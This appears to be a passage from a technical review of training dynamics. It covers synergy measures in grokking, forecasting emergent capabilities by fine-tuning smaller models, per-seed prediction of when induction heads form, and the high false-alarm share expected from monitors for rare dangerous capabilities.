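Shuffling preserves each neuron's relationship to the answer, so the information each neuron has on its own does not change. It changes only how the neurons' values are combined. Shuffling therefore destroys a bit that two neurons encode as XOR but has no effect when both neurons hold a copy of the bit. BROJA calculates redundancy and unique information from each neuron's separate relationship to the answer, so only synergy can change under BROJA. Some synergy may remain. In the AND system, for example, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.23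 bits.

Clauw and colleagues suggested dropping out the synergistic neurons, but dropout would also remove the information each neuron carries alone. Shuffling preserves that information at first, but the weights will adapt, so researchers would need to keep measuring it. Shuffling also adds noise, so a control group would receive ordinary noise that raises the training loss by the same amount.

Lin and Wang's experiments suggest how to time the intervention. They saved the full state of a run at many points on the plateau, briefly changed weight decay in copies of each saved state, then restored the original value and recorded when each copy generalised. They ran about 239,000 copies across three tasks. Early in the plateau, the strength of the change had no consistent effect on timing. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, more weight decay led to earlier generalisation and less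 delayed it. Shuffling briefly at different points could similarly show when joint dependence matters.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Synergy rises and redundancy falls during the jump, and shuffling then delays generalisation more than noise does | Supports the conjecture |
| Synergy peaks earlier and falls during the jump in most seeds | Counts against the conjecture, whatever shuffling does |
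| Shuffling never delays generalisation more than noise does | Counts against synergy as a cause |
| Shuffling delays generalisation only when applied before the jump | Synergy may help to build the solution, but not at the time the conjecture says |

With about 100 seeds that generalise, the estimated share showing each pattern would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict stronger ones

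Developers of large models usually want to know whether the next model will have a capability that current ones lack. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict this by fine-tuning current models on the task. They found that models start to beat random guessing at a higher pretraining loss when fine-tuned than when given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data raises that loss further, so even weaker models beat guessing.

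They described accuracy with a flat line that turns upwards once the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a point $E$:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^\alpha + C$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Suppose the turning point is at a loss of 2.2 with 6,400 examples and 2.0 with 400. If $\alpha = 1$, extending the curve to the five examples in a prompt puts the turning point at 1.68. A larger model should then start to succeed without fine-tuning once its loss falls to 1.68.

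Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (nats are the units of a loss that uses natural logarithms). On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the turning point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on the other two benchmarks they needed models trained with about half.

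They also predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve problems from APPS, a difficult coding benchmark, at around 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no way to check this. The forecast put the turning point 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-weight model, so an error of even 0.1 nats can greatly change the predicted model size.

The method predicts the model loss at which a capability will appear, not when it will appear in a single training run, and it doesn't explain the capability. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability the model already has. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as AI agent tasks. Overall performance is easier to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which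 compute predicted average scores on BIG-Bench but not scores on individual tasks.

### Forecasting a single run

Work from 2025 and 2026 also forecasts when changes happen during training. Aoyama and colleagues predict when induction heads form, but their method gives every seed the same forecast. Howe makes a separate forecast for each seed, using the fact that a previous-token head forms before the induction head that depends on it.

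Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, and they learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which runs passed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, because it detected the jump as it began. A correlation without a lead time is therefore weak evidence that a measure can forecast a capability.

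Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them produced a false alarm. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the previous-token head formed in all ten runs in which induction was impossible. These false alarms disappeared when the prediction also required an early sign of copying.

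Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the 975-step interval, so it was not a general rule. After examining 80 runs, Howe replaced it with a ratio, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appears. The ratio held in five new runs at another learning rate. This evidence is promising but covers only one capability in small models. Howe is also the sole author and registered the predictions in a personal code repository.

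*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted a constant to five public Pythia models and used it, without refitting, to predict when a capability would appear in six other public models. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, with a median error of 5%. In a separate check, the chosen precursor had an error of 8.7%, compared with 42.5% for random heads. However, five of the six new models were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the same data, so they were closely related to the first five.

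Public checkpoints are poorly suited to testing forecasts for individual seeds. Howe found that all five Pythia models in one comparison acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, so a forecast that ignored their internal activity could have been accurate. The PolyPythias offer several seeds per size, but their checkpoints are too far apart to show most differences in timing. For most capabilities that worry developers, researchers also don't know of any precursor to watch.

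### False alarms when a capability is rare

Even an accurate warning sign can be wrong most of the time if the capability is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training runs will develop a dangerous capability. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs that develop the capability | 9 | 1 |
| 990 runs that do not | about 50 | about 940 |

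Only 9 of about 59 alarms are correct, or 15%. The 5% false-alarm rate has to apply to a whole run. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 154 checkpoints would raise at least one false alarm in 79% of harmless runs.

Half the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.9% per run. Howe saw no false alarms from the combined warning sign in 33 runs where induction was impossible, but a true rate of 8.7% would still produce that result one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 0.9% with the same confidence would take about 330 such runs without a false alarm.
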